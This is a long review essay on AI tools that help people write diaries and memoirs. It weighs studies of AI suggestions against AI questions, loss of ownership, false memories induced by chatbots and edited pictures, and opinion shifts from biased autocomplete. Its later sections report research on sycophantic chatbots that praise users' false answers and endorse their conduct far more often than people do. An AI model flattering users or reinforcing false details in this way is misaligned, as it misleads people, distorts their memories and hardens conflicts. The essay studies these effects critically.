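If the AI had only asked the nurse questions, her chapter would still end with rhubarb crumble. It is less clear whether writing her own sentences would also have done her more good. In an experiment with 401 people writing about gratitude, those who got suggested wording from an AI felt slightly better immediately afterwards than those who got questions. But the more of the AI's wording people accepted, the less they felt that the text was theirs. There is no comparable evidence yet on writing about painful experiences, where the answer would matter most.

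### Tools that ask or suggest

Some AI diary tools provide scaffolding but leave all the writing to the person. Most studies of these tools can't show what the scaffolding can do, because they have no comparison group. In the review by Liu and colleagues, 35 of the 45 studies compared people only with themselves, for example before and after using a tool, and 27 had 25 participants or fewer.

MindScape, one of these tools, condenses a phone's record of location, steps and screen time into a short summary, which a language model uses to write diary prompts. A student who has hardly left her room since Sunday might get a question about that. Twenty college students used MindScape for eight weeks and answered weekly surveys. No comparison group kept an ordinary diary, so a change in mood could have come from the AI's questions, from keeping a diary or from the end of exams. Liu and colleagues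 also point out that mistakes in the phone data carry over into the prompts, so the student might get a question about a gym visit she never made.

*Resonance* (Zulfikar, Chiaravalloti and colleagues, 2025) tested a diary tool of the same name, with a control group that isolates the AI's part. The tool suggests things to do. For example, someone who has written about a camping trip and a grandfather's telescope, and now mentions a space documentary, might get the idea of a stargazing picnic. The person then spends 30 seconds imagining it and describes the scene. For two weeks, 28 people used the full tool, while 27 kept a diary on the same website without the suggestions or the imagining.

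| | Diary with AI suggestions | Diary only |
|---|---|---|
| Depression score before (0 to 24) | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| Depression score after two weeks | 4.96 | 6.14 |
| Positive mood just before an entry (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| Positive mood just after an entry | 3.17 | 3.44 |

Zulfikar and colleagues report a significant drop in depression in the group with suggestions and no significant change in the other group. The difference between the two changes is about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly twice the average effect of expressive writing in the 2023 meta-analysis. However, a significant drop in only one group is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the groups. The analysis also leaves out 16 of the 71 people who started, mostly people who didn't keep up the daily writing.

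Positive mood, however, rose significantly after an ordinary entry but not after an entry with a suggestion. It rose more when people expected to follow the suggestion, but they said they were not at all or only slightly likely to follow 134 of the 331 suggestions (40%).

*Not All Nudges Land* (2026) reports that some behaviours respond better than others to nudges from an AI journal, and that some intentions never lead to change. If Resonance did relieve depression, it may have done so by getting people out stargazing, which has little to do with who writes the words.

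A much larger trial provides even less evidence about the AI's effect. *Digital Journaling Enables Privacy-Preserving Behavioral Phenotyping and Real-time Risk Monitoring at Scale* (Milham, Low and colleagues, 2026) tested an app called Mirror for eight weeks with 507 young adults who had mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety and depression. At the end, and again a month later, those who journaled were 0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations less anxious than the controls, which means the average journaler was less anxious than about 57% of the controls. The effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, although a separate analysis put the probability of some reduction in anxiety at 90 to 97%. The measured reduction is close to that from writing without any app.

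The Child Mind Institute says its journaling app, Mirror, uses AI to summarise entries. The registry entry for a trial of the app, the institute's *Mirror Journaling App Study*, lists four groups: guided journaling with mood tracking, free journaling with mood tracking, mood tracking alone, and information about mental health resources. Comparing guided with free journaling could show whether prompts and feedback help. No two groups differ only in whether they have AI, so the trial can't show what the AI adds.

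Milham and colleagues found that entries with signs that someone might harm themselves or others were most likely late at night and overnight, and tended to follow a stretch of low mood and low energy. Anyone designing a diary tool should therefore expect some people to use it late at night when they are in distress.

Among cancer survivors, the reported effects are far larger. *AI‐Enhanced Versus Clinician‐Guided Expressive Writing* (2026) describes a trial in which 120 people spent four weeks doing expressive writing with either an AI's help or a clinician's guidance, or received their usual care. Compared with usual care, depression fell by 0.92 standard deviations with the AI and 0.98 with the clinician, and anxiety fell by 0.59 and 0.66, respectively. The clinicians were clearly better at reducing fear that the cancer would progress.

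Again, nobody wrote without help, so all of the benefit could have come from the writing, the attention or the expectation of getting better. Usual care is also as weak a comparison as a waiting list. With about 37 people finishing in each group, the difference between two kinds of help would have to be nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the AI relieves depression as well as a clinician does.

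### Questions against suggested wording

In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) directly compared scaffolding with co-writing. They randomly assigned 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing either a letter thanking someone or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Everyone had help from Ami, a GPT-4o assistant.

About half of the participants saw a question from Ami in a side panel when they stopped typing for 20 seconds, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. The others saw a suggested continuation of their text after a pause of about one second. One person who typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying" saw "thank you for always being there for me" in faded type and could press Tab to accept it.

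The table shows which kind of help did better on each measure. The *p*-values for well-being come from comparing how much people changed from before to after writing.

| Measure | Better with | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of positive over negative feelings | Suggested wording | .007 |
| Positive feelings | Suggested wording | .037 |
| Negative feelings | No significant difference | .085 |
| Life satisfaction | No significant difference | .91 |
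| Gratitude | No significant difference | .63 |
| Feeling moved or uplifted | No significant difference | .72 |
| Ease of use | Suggested wording | .003 |
| Ownership, on a slider from "me" to "AI" | Questions | .006 |
| Ownership, on a questionnaire | No significant difference | .33 |
| How much people disclosed, rated by a language model | No significant difference | .75 |

The balance of feelings, which could range from −24 to 24, rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points with suggested wording, but stayed the same or fell by up to half a point with questions. Life satisfaction depended more on what people wrote, and rose more after a reflection than after a letter. Negative feelings also increased across the experiment as a whole, perhaps because thinking hard about someone you love reminds you of what you have lost or failed to say.

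Bui and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran. With six measures of well-being, a standard correction lowers the significance threshold from .05 to about .008. The result for the balance of feelings just passes, but the result for positive feelings doesn't. The two results also overlap, because they calculated the balance by subtracting negative feelings from positive ones.

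The two versions of Ami differed in speed and reliability as well as in who supplied the words, so differences in their results may not be due to authorship alone. The suggested wording appeared almost at once, whereas people had to pause for 20 seconds or press a button to get a question. Among those who were supposed to get questions, 16% said that Ami was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% of the others. Reading a warm sentence may also lift people's mood whether or not it makes them reflect.

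Most people who got suggested wording used little of it. They accepted about 12% of the suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections. One person who mostly didn't take the suggestions wrote that they "spurred my thought process." Someone who asks a chatbot for a finished page is in a different position, and we can learn little about that case from the experiment.

People who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership of the text (a correlation of −0.43 on the slider) and less control over it (−0.24 and −0.29 on two measures). The lower sense of ownership may partly be accurate, since people who take more from the AI should give it more credit. The researchers also didn't assign people to accept more or fewer suggestions, and those with little to say may have accepted more and felt less involved from the start. People who accepted more had a better opinion of the tool, but accepting more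 had no significant link with any improvement in well-being.

People's written comments about the tools suggest a difference that the questionnaires may have missed. Twelve per cent of those who got questions from the AI said that the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who got wording. Thirteen per cent of those who got wording complained that the AI had interrupted their thoughts, compared with 6% of those who got questions. One person described having something in mind, "then boom, I am reading what it is writing".

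Every participant had AI help and wrote only once, so the experiment can't show that AI improves on writing alone or that any benefit lasts. The risk of letting an AI write the words also depends on the subject. An AI can safely guess that "Thank you for always being there for me" fits nearly anyone who deserves a letter of thanks, but it has no equally safe guess about why the man and his brother fell out, and a wrong one could do more damage.

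### Borrowed feelings

In an older study, *DiaryMate* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024), some students accepted the AI's account of what they felt. The 24 students, in South Korea, used a diary tool that suggested up to five sentences at a time, either from keywords such as "chores, tired, roommate" or as a continuation of what the student had already written. In ten days they wrote 215 entries and asked for suggestions 932 times. They used a suggested sentence in 434 of those cases, a little under half.

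Many of them liked having something to compare their feelings with. One student who feeds street cats got the sentence "I hope cats live a long and healthy life" and realised that she had been thinking the same thing. She may have recognised her own thought or adopted a kind sentence because she liked it, and even she might find it hard to tell which.

For others, the feelings the AI described replaced their own. "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said," one student told the researchers. Another reread the entries and felt they were "someone else's story". A student who used to organise her thoughts while writing found she stopped thinking altogether when the AI's sentences appeared.

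The sentences borrowed from the AI weren't always comforting. One student's diary included this: "I feel so stupid. I blamed myself and regretted being so emotional." The AI may only have saved the student some typing if they already felt that way. Otherwise, it gave them a harsh first-person judgement that they might not have reached alone. Research on brooding connects this kind of thinking with depression.

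Kim and colleagues don't report how many students had this experience, and they had no comparison group. All the students were in science and technology, and the model, HyperCLOVA, is several generations old. A current model would probably guess a writer's feelings more accurately. That would prevent some mistakes but could make the remaining ones harder to notice.

More encouragingly, students who asked the tool for more continuations wrote longer entries (a correlation of 0.58), but the number of suggested sentences they used was not significantly linked to length. Kim and colleagues think browsing the suggestions led students to write more of their own. Alternatively, people who write long diaries may get stuck more often and ask for more help.

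### Whose text is it?

One of the DiaryMate students put quotation marks around the sentences she took from the AI, because otherwise she didn't feel that she had written the journal. Few people are likely to do this, and without the marks, other readers can't tell which sentences came from the AI.

People also sometimes claim text that doesn't feel like theirs. Bui and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Draxler and colleagues on this "AI ghostwriter effect", in which participants did not feel they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. This may do no harm on a birthday card, but the nurse's grandchildren will read every "I" in her memoir as her, and she might not think to tell them that the AI added the detail about trembling hands.

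People seem to accept more of an AI's suggestions when they ask for them. In CoAuthor, a 2022 study of stories and argumentative essays that Bui and colleagues also describe, writers had to request suggestions, and they accepted 72% of them. The gratitude writers, who mostly received suggestions without asking, accepted far fewer. The CoAuthor writers still wrote 73% of the final text themselves, so a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that the AI wrote most of the text.

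*Reactive Writers* (Bhat et al., 2026) describes how people who write with AI move from coming up with ideas to evaluating the AI's ideas. In a diary, this changes the question the writer is answering. The man who begins by asking himself what he felt when his brother put down his keys may end up asking whether "humiliated" sounds right. "Betrayed" and "ashamed" might sound right too, and each word would lead to a different next sentence.

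The loss of ownership is a good reason to be careful with a memoir. It's less clear that losing ownership makes writing less helpful to the writer, since the gratitude writers who felt less ownership weren't shown to benefit less. Some people may also want words they don't quite own. Someone who can't yet say "I was frightened" might find it easier to accept the sentence from an AI than to write it, and might take responsibility for it later.

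### Letting the person write last

*The House with a Million Windows* reverses the usual order of co-writing. The person writes the first version, the AI writes several more, and the person writes the last.

1. The user arrives at a mysterious house in a text adventure and tells its Gatekeeper a true story in up to 300 words, preferably about something that still troubles them.
2. The AI summarises the story, and the user checks the summary and adds details about the people in it.
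3. The user chooses windows to look through. Behind each one, the AI retells the story in the manner of a famous work, such as *Pride and Prejudice*. The user can ask for changes and see the rules that the AI followed.
4. After three windows, the user tells the story again in up to 500 words. The AI's versions are there to consult, but the instructions say that this one should be the user's own.

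Forty people in Britain and Ireland tried it, and the whole study typically took them just under an hour. Their average score on a narrative identity questionnaire, which measures how much people rely on stories for their sense of self, rose from 4.55 to 4.75. The increase was statistically significant and equal to about 0.4 of the standard deviation between people. It came mainly from questions about drawing lessons from one's past and about positive themes.

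The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise in scores came from the AI. People who have just spent most of an hour on a story from their own life may well say that such stories matter to them, with or without the AI. Comparing them with a group that told its story twice, with a puzzle in between, would have separated the two effects. The questionnaire also doesn't measure relief, so a higher score may not mean that anyone felt better about what had happened.

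The second versions scored as more positive on an automatic measure that runs from −1 to 1, with the average rising from 0.32 to 0.61. But longer texts tend to get more extreme scores on this measure, and the second version had a higher word limit. On a different measure, designed for literary texts, the second versions showed more emotion of every kind. Happiness rose from 0.81 to 0.90, sadness from 0.65 to 0.79, and anger from 0.36 to 0.47. So people don't seem to have simply copied the AI's usual cheerfulness, and some may have felt free to include more of their anger.

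The team also asked ten experts on AI and narrative from its own professional network to try the system. The experts found many of the AI's versions clichéd or overwrought. Some were annoyed when a version got the facts wrong, and a few found the overblown style offensive given what they had written about. Others found the mistakes useful. One thought a wrong version could provoke people to disagree and so "think more about what the truth actually is". Another said the mismatches in tone helped locate "my own emotional position more precisely".

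This suggests that an obviously wrong version may be safer than a nearly right one. If an AI retells the nurse's winter as a comedy of manners, with the ward sister making witty remarks, she won't mistake it for her memory. She may even notice that the sister never joked and wonder why. The rewrite with the trembling hands was close enough to what happened that she could approve it without questioning it. Nobody has tested this, and ten experts who enjoy literary experiments may react differently from someone who is grieving. One of the windows, a melancholy version modelled on Edgar Allan Poe, could unexpectedly upset a person who is already low, and some of the experts wanted warnings.

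### Is the effort what helps?

*The House with a Million Windows* starts from the worry that people who skip the effort of writing also lose a chance to think through their experience. This worry has some support from the experiment in which writing about a worst experience helped more than thinking about it, since writing takes more effort.

In narrative exposure therapy, the therapist writes the account, yet trials suggest that the treatment relieves PTSD. This is a problem for the simplest form of the argument, that the benefit comes from writing the words oneself. However, patients still recall the events and correct the text. This points to a narrower version of the argument, in which the useful effort lies in remembering, choosing and connecting events, and who writes the sentences matters much less.

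On that view, the three people from the beginning could lose different amounts. The nurse has talked for forty minutes before the AI writes anything, so she has already done much of the remembering. The man has written his entry and asked the AI to make it read better. He loses little if the AI tidies his sentences, but if it also supplies the reason for the row, he may lose the part that could have helped him. The woman in the spare room has only typed a request. She may enjoy the story or see herself differently in it, but any benefit would have to come from reading, and the writing trials provide almost no evidence about that.

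Effort also puts people off. Most of the nurses who enrolled in the online writing programme never finished it. Several DiaryMate students said the first sentence was the hardest. Gratitude writers mentioned help with ideas more often than any other benefit, whichever version of Ami they had. If AI help halved the benefit of each session but tripled the number of people who finished, it would do more good overall. For someone who broods, more work on the story could also mean more brooding, as it may have for some of the recently separated adults.

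An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would recruit people with a painful experience that is now over and interview each of them about it for the same length of time, so that everyone does the same amount of remembering aloud. They would then randomly assign people to spend an hour in one of these ways:

- writing about the experience alone;
- writing about it in their own words, with questions from an AI;
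- correcting a first-person account that an AI has drafted from their interview;
- reading an AI's account without changing it;
- describing their day.

If the benefit comes from composing, the people who write should be less distressed months later than those who correct or read a draft. If people mainly need a coherent account, reading one should help as much as writing one. If the experts are right that disagreeing with the AI is useful, correcting a draft should help more than reading it. If the groups with an AI account do no better than the people who described their day, any benefit may have come entirely from the interview, or nothing may have helped. The researchers would also have to count dropouts and ask participants later whether the account is true.

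Such an experiment would need nearly 5,500 people, about eleven times as many as the Mirror trial. With about 1,090 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between writing and reading if it were as large as the entire average benefit of expressive writing, 0.12 standard deviations. The gratitude experiment had about 200 people for each kind of help, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

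The study of FutureLetter, one of the tools in the review by Liu and colleagues, may have the closest existing design. When writers stalled, the tool offered them a fixed message of encouragement, text suggested by a language model or a reflective question, depending on their group. This comes close to including the group without AI that the gratitude experiment lacked. But the study had at most 100 participants across its three groups, so it could only have reliably detected a difference several times larger than expressive writing usually makes.

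## Can an AI's wording change what people remember or believe?

The AI wrote that the retired nurse's hands trembled when she stripped the bed. She never said that, but if she approves the sentence because it reads well, she may later remember it happening. Decades of experiments show that slanted retellings and invented descriptions can change what people remember, and the first experiments with chatbots and AI-edited pictures had similar results. Most of these experiments used staged or made-up events, so they are only indirect evidence about memoirs. The evidence on opinions is more direct and shows that when people write with a biased AI, their views shift slightly towards its bias.

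### Remembering where a detail came from

When people remember an event, they rebuild it from what they kept of it, what they know about similar events and what they have heard since. *Remember You* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate the dead, describes how people keep revising their memories to make them more coherent.

People also have to work out where each detail came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories* (Wade, Garry and colleagues) describes this as a judgement that people usually make quickly and without noticing. A detail that feels familiar is easy to mistake for something that happened, even if the person only imagined it or read it somewhere. A memoir draft could easily cause this mistake because it is written in the first person and set somewhere the person has really been.

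### Slanted letters about a roommate

*Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories* (Tversky and Marsh, 2000) tested whether people who slant a story come to remember it that way. Seventy-five Stanford students read about a week with two new roommates, each of whom did nine sociable, nine annoying and nine neutral things. A third then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority. Another third complained about one to the housing office, and the rest wrote down everything they could remember about one. Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall the original story.

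The letter writers remembered an average of 4.46 of the nine acts that suited their letter by the roommate they had written about, and 3.87 of the nine by the other roommate. They also tended to attribute the other roommate's matching acts to the one in their letter. Both effects narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference in memory was clear only after a complaint. In a second experiment, students who had complained recognised 7.2 of the nine annoying acts by the roommate they had complained about and 6.2 of the other's.

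Practice explains some of this, since the students who complained had just gone over the annoying acts. It doesn't explain why they confused the two roommates, because they had rarely done so in their letters. Tversky and Marsh think writing the letter also gave students a general impression that guided their recall. In their fourth experiment, memory was biased even when the letters contained hardly any specific events.

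A co-writer may therefore change what someone remembers without inventing an incident. If an AI rewrites the man's diary entry around the idea that his brother never listens, he might later recall the interruptions and forget the times his brother let him finish. But the students wrote their own letters, and the people in them were fictional. Someone who only reads an AI's version gets less practice and might be less affected.

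### A balloon ride that never happened

Other researchers have given people false memories of entire events. They typically collect true stories about a person's childhood from a relative, add a false one, and interview the person about all of them. Wade and colleagues report that across 13 such studies, an average of 37% of people described memories or mental images of the false event.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis that applied one standard to eight earlier studies with 423 people. The analysis classed 30.4% of cases as false memories and another 23% as partly accepting the suggested event. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included details about the person, the researchers had people imagine the event, and there was no photo of it.

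In 2005 Garry and Wade found that a written description of a childhood hot-air balloon ride, about 45 words long, produced more false memories than a doctored photo of the ride. They argued that a description leaves people free to imagine the scene and fill it in from their own lives.

Wade and colleagues later showed 53 people both kinds of evidence, in different orders. By the last interview, a week after the first, people who started with the description reported more false memories and images than those who started with the photo. One of them remembered "feeling the heat as well, of the flame", and that the man working the burner wore gloves. However, the first interview did not show the advantage for descriptions that Garry and Wade had found. Nobody reported anything false until the interviewer asked them to spend a minute picturing the event.

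A memoir draft is also a written description with personal details. But the balloon participants thought a relative had confirmed the ride, whereas the nurse knows that a machine wrote her page. Still, trembling hands are much easier to believe in than a forgotten balloon ride.

### An invented teenager

Writing fiction may have a similar effect. Nourkova, Bernstein and Loftus (2004), in *Biography becomes autobiography*, had 51 students rate, from 1 to 8, how sure they were that various things had happened to them between the ages of 15 and 17. A week later, the students wrote a story about a fictional 16-year-old called John that included events such as a broken hand, and then repeated the ratings for their own lives. Their confidence increased for 23.2% of the events related to John's story, compared with 16.7% of the others.

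The effect was significant only among students who had been through a life-changing event in the previous 18 months. Nourkova and colleagues had predicted this because they thought such an event distances people from their earlier lives and makes memories of them easier to distort. The newly divorced woman has also been through such an event recently, and she has asked for a story about someone else.

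The difference between the groups was small, though. Confidence rose by 0.29 points among students with a recent life-changing event and by 0.18 among the rest. The study also measured confidence rather than accuracy, so some students may have become more confident because John's broken hand reminded them of a real one.

### Chatbots and edited pictures

Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which assumed something false, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. Some filled in an online form, and others answered a chatbot that only asked the questions. A third group answered a chatbot that also agreed with their answers and elaborated on them. If someone accepted that there was a car, this chatbot praised their attention to detail and mentioned possible footage of the vehicle. A control group skipped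 these questions.

The table shows how many of the five false details people remembered, on average, as a percentage.

| How people answered the misleading questions | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer them (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

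The form and the chatbot that only asked questions did not differ significantly, so the agreeable chatbot's feedback seems to have caused most of the additional harm. That feedback combined praise with repetition of the false detail, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The gap between the agreeable chatbot and the control group narrowed from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points over the week because the control group's mistakes increased. People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot remained more confident in their false memories.

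AI-edited pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 pictures and, after another task, showed most participants altered versions. Some edits added soldiers to a scene or changed a person's appearance. People who saw AI-generated videos of the edited pictures had 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as people who saw the originals again. They may partly have been recalling the version they had seen last.

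In *Slip Through the Chat*, a 2025 experiment by the same group with 180 participants, talking to a misleading chatbot gave people more false memories than reading a misleading summary. If this is also true of memoirs, discussing a chapter at length with an AI could affect memory more than reading its draft once. But PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* points out that the researchers tested memory immediately, and that the article participants had read meant nothing to them personally.

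*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) is more relevant to co-writing, because it tested whether people remember what an AI contributed. 184 people thought of ideas and wrote them up, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at identifying the source of work they had done with AI. They did worst when they had used the AI for either the idea or the write-up but not both, and they tended to overestimate how well they remembered. The work is split in this way when an AI writes a memoir from someone's spoken memories. People who forget that an AI wrote a sentence won't necessarily believe the event it describes happened, but they lose a good reason to doubt it.

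None of these AI experiments tested memories of the participants' own lives. An AI did write autobiographies for the adults who tried the early StorySage prototype, and they noticed invented details. So people can catch such errors while the draft is new. Asking them a year later which details were real would be a harder test.

### Opinions shift too

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose suggestions favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size was about 0.2 whichever side the model argued.

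The people with a writing assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. Few noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Of those who already agreed with the slant, 10% found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

At the end of the study, Jakesch and colleagues also asked people what they had thought before it. Those answers differed between the groups too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Writing with the model may therefore have slightly changed what people remembered believing, although some may just have been guessing.

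*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, people writing about standardised testing moved nearly half a point towards the AI's view on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

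In the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty weeks in advance, so they could track how each person's opinion changed. They warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. They did not test how long the shift lasted in either experiment.

One possible reason for the shift is that people infer what they think from what they have just written. This could also happen when they write about their own childhood. People know far more about their fathers than about fracking, so they may be harder to sway. But they may have no firm view of what a father meant by his silence, which is a matter of interpretation.

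*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in writing suggestions, cites evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more than shorter ones. It also describes research in which predictive text with a positive slant led people to write more positive reviews. Language models tend to write tidy, hopeful plots, so an AI that drafts whole chapters might nudge people towards a tidier, more hopeful view of their past.

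The failed warnings suggest that a general notice saying "AI can make mistakes" won't protect a memoirist. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. Software could highlight every detail in the nurse's draft that wasn't in her recording. She could then check each one, which may work better than general caution.

### How the trembling hands could become a memory

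1. The nurse notices that the AI has added the trembling hands, but she likes the sentence and keeps it.
2. She rereads the chapter and pictures the scene. In the balloon experiment, false memories appeared only after people had done this.
3. She reads the chapter aloud to her family at Christmas, and the phrase becomes familiar.
4. She forgets which words the AI added. In *The AI Memory Gap*, a week was long enough for people to start making such mistakes.
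5. A granddaughter asks whether she was frightened. The trembling hands come to mind easily and seem right for a young nurse who has just lost a patient, so she takes them for a memory. She may then add a detail of her own, as the balloon rider did with the gloves.

Researchers have evidence for the main links in this chain, but it comes from separate experiments with different material, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a person would get from the first step to the last. The nurse might remember hesitating over the phrase, or play back her recording. The AI's guess that her hands trembled is plausible and may be right, but fifty years later she may have no way to check it.

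The AI's mistake can have greater consequences as the nurse's own memory fades. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, distinguishes between acquiring a false belief from an AI and remembering something differently because of it. If the nurse relies on her book at 85 to recall the ward, the mistake will have become part of how she remembers it.

### Every retelling changes something

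People changed their stories long before AI. Marsh and Tversky (2004), in *Spinning the stories of our lives*, had people record how they retold events from their own lives to others. Participants called 61% of their retellings distorted, for example by exaggeration or omission, but did not consider all of these inaccurate. According to In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, 76% of the events that people told more than once changed from one telling to another, and people attributed the changes to having different audiences. A human ghostwriter could also have added the detail of the nurse's trembling hands.

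This is a good answer to the objection that an AI would spoil an otherwise accurate memory, but the AI's additions can still do harm. When the nurse exaggerates, she usually starts from something she remembers, whereas the AI fills gaps with what tends to happen in other people's stories. She can also tell the story differently next month, while the printed chapter stays the same.

An AI can also help people remember. In *I Recall the Past* (2025), people used AI to make pictures of places and traditions they knew, and unexpected elements in the pictures sometimes brought back details and feelings. Some of those details may have been wrong. One participant could still tell the pictures from the memory because the pictures were more vivid and more crowded. Such differences are easier to notice in a picture of a crowd than in a sentence about how someone felt.

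Some people want a softer version of the past. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that AI-edited pictures might help people with trauma or depression by making their memories more positive, but their experiment did not test this. Leaving an argument out of a wedding chapter does little harm. But someone who asks for a scene in which their father apologised knows at first that he didn't. The scene can become a false memory only if they forget this, which they may never have wanted to do. They may not need to believe the scene, either. The title of *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of AI photo editing and remembering, suggests that people can enjoy an altered version while knowing it is altered.

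### Testimony and family disputes

A wrong detail matters most when other people will act on it. A witness who asks a chatbot to tidy up a statement could come away with a false detail and too much confidence in it. Chan and colleagues produced this effect with only 10 to 20 minutes of conversation. In an account of abuse, an invented detail could harm an innocent person or give a lawyer grounds to attack an otherwise true account. Anyone who may have to testify should write down or record what they remember before discussing it with a chatbot.

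People trying to recover childhood memories should also be careful. Wade and colleagues mention self-help books that recommend looking at old photos or questioning relatives to bring back lost memories. A chatbot that asks someone to picture what might have happened in a house they barely remember is using much the same technique that produced the false memories of balloon rides. These experiments don't show that any particular person's memory of abuse is false.

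In family disputes, a story can shift blame even if everyone agrees on the facts. In *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time* (McGregor and Holmes, 1999), people told a story about a conflict in a fictional relationship. Two weeks later, their views on blame were biased towards the story they had told, and biased memory did not fully explain this. So the man could remember every word of the row correctly and still blame his brother more after a month of one-sided diary entries.

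He might also treat his chat history as proof. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) warns that an AI's detailed, searchable records can seem more authoritative than a person's memory, even when its summaries are selective. The paper is about disputes between a user and an AI, but the same could happen between brothers. The man's chat history shows what he told the chatbot that night, and his brother may have a chat history that blames the man.

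## What happens when the AI takes the storyteller's side?

The man's chatbot has only the entry he wrote while he was still angry, and it can't get his brother's version. He has also asked it to make the entry read better. A gripping account of a row usually has someone to side with and someone to blame, so improving the writing can strengthen his case before the AI gives any opinion of it.

Training on people's preferences adds to the problem. People often prefer agreement, so this training encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. A user who is told that his brother has always been selfish can't look that up as he could the capital of France.

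In experiments, people who discussed a real conflict with an agreeable chatbot became surer that they were right, and less willing to reconcile, than people whose chatbot criticised them. It is less clear that agreement does more harm than a neutral reply. Doctors have described a few patients who developed delusions during long conversations with a chatbot, though other causes were usually present.

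### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models more than 11,000 messages and counted how many of the answers that took a clear position endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. For ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. That probably means 48 percentage points, or about 87% of answers, because the results for the three sets of messages (48, 51 and 47) average to about 49, which matches the paper's headline figure of 49%.

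The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models still endorsed the user in 51% of cases. In the third set, the models endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

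The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

These percentages describe models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are several generations old, so we can't tell from them how often a current model would side with the man. Even the least sycophantic of the 11 was far above the human rate, so later models would have had to improve a lot to match it.

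### Agreement compared with criticism

Cheng and colleagues then tested how this agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either treated their behaviour as justified or disapproved of it. In two others, people imagined themselves in a conflict where outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply from an AI. The table shows the differences between the groups with the agreeable and critical AIs, on scales from 1 to 7.

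| Experiment | How right people felt | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author changed the results. Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had used the critical AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the agreeable one. The man might well ask for help with a letter like this.

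People rated the agreeable AI's answers as better, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair", although it mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

These experiments had no neutral AI, so the gap could come from agreement making people stubborn or from criticism making them reconsider. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who talked to an agreeable AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to the neutral one.

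This weakens the case against agreement but doesn't overturn it. Blaming the other person is a different measure from feeling in the right. Cheng's team also found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so a chatbot that tidies the man's entry without comment might still seem to be on his side.

Warning people that a chatbot may be sycophantic does little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people an agreeable chatbot and told some of them that it might validate them even when they were wrong. Those who were warned trusted it slightly less than those who weren't, but they felt just as right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. Every participant used the agreeable chatbot, so this experiment can't confirm the original effect.

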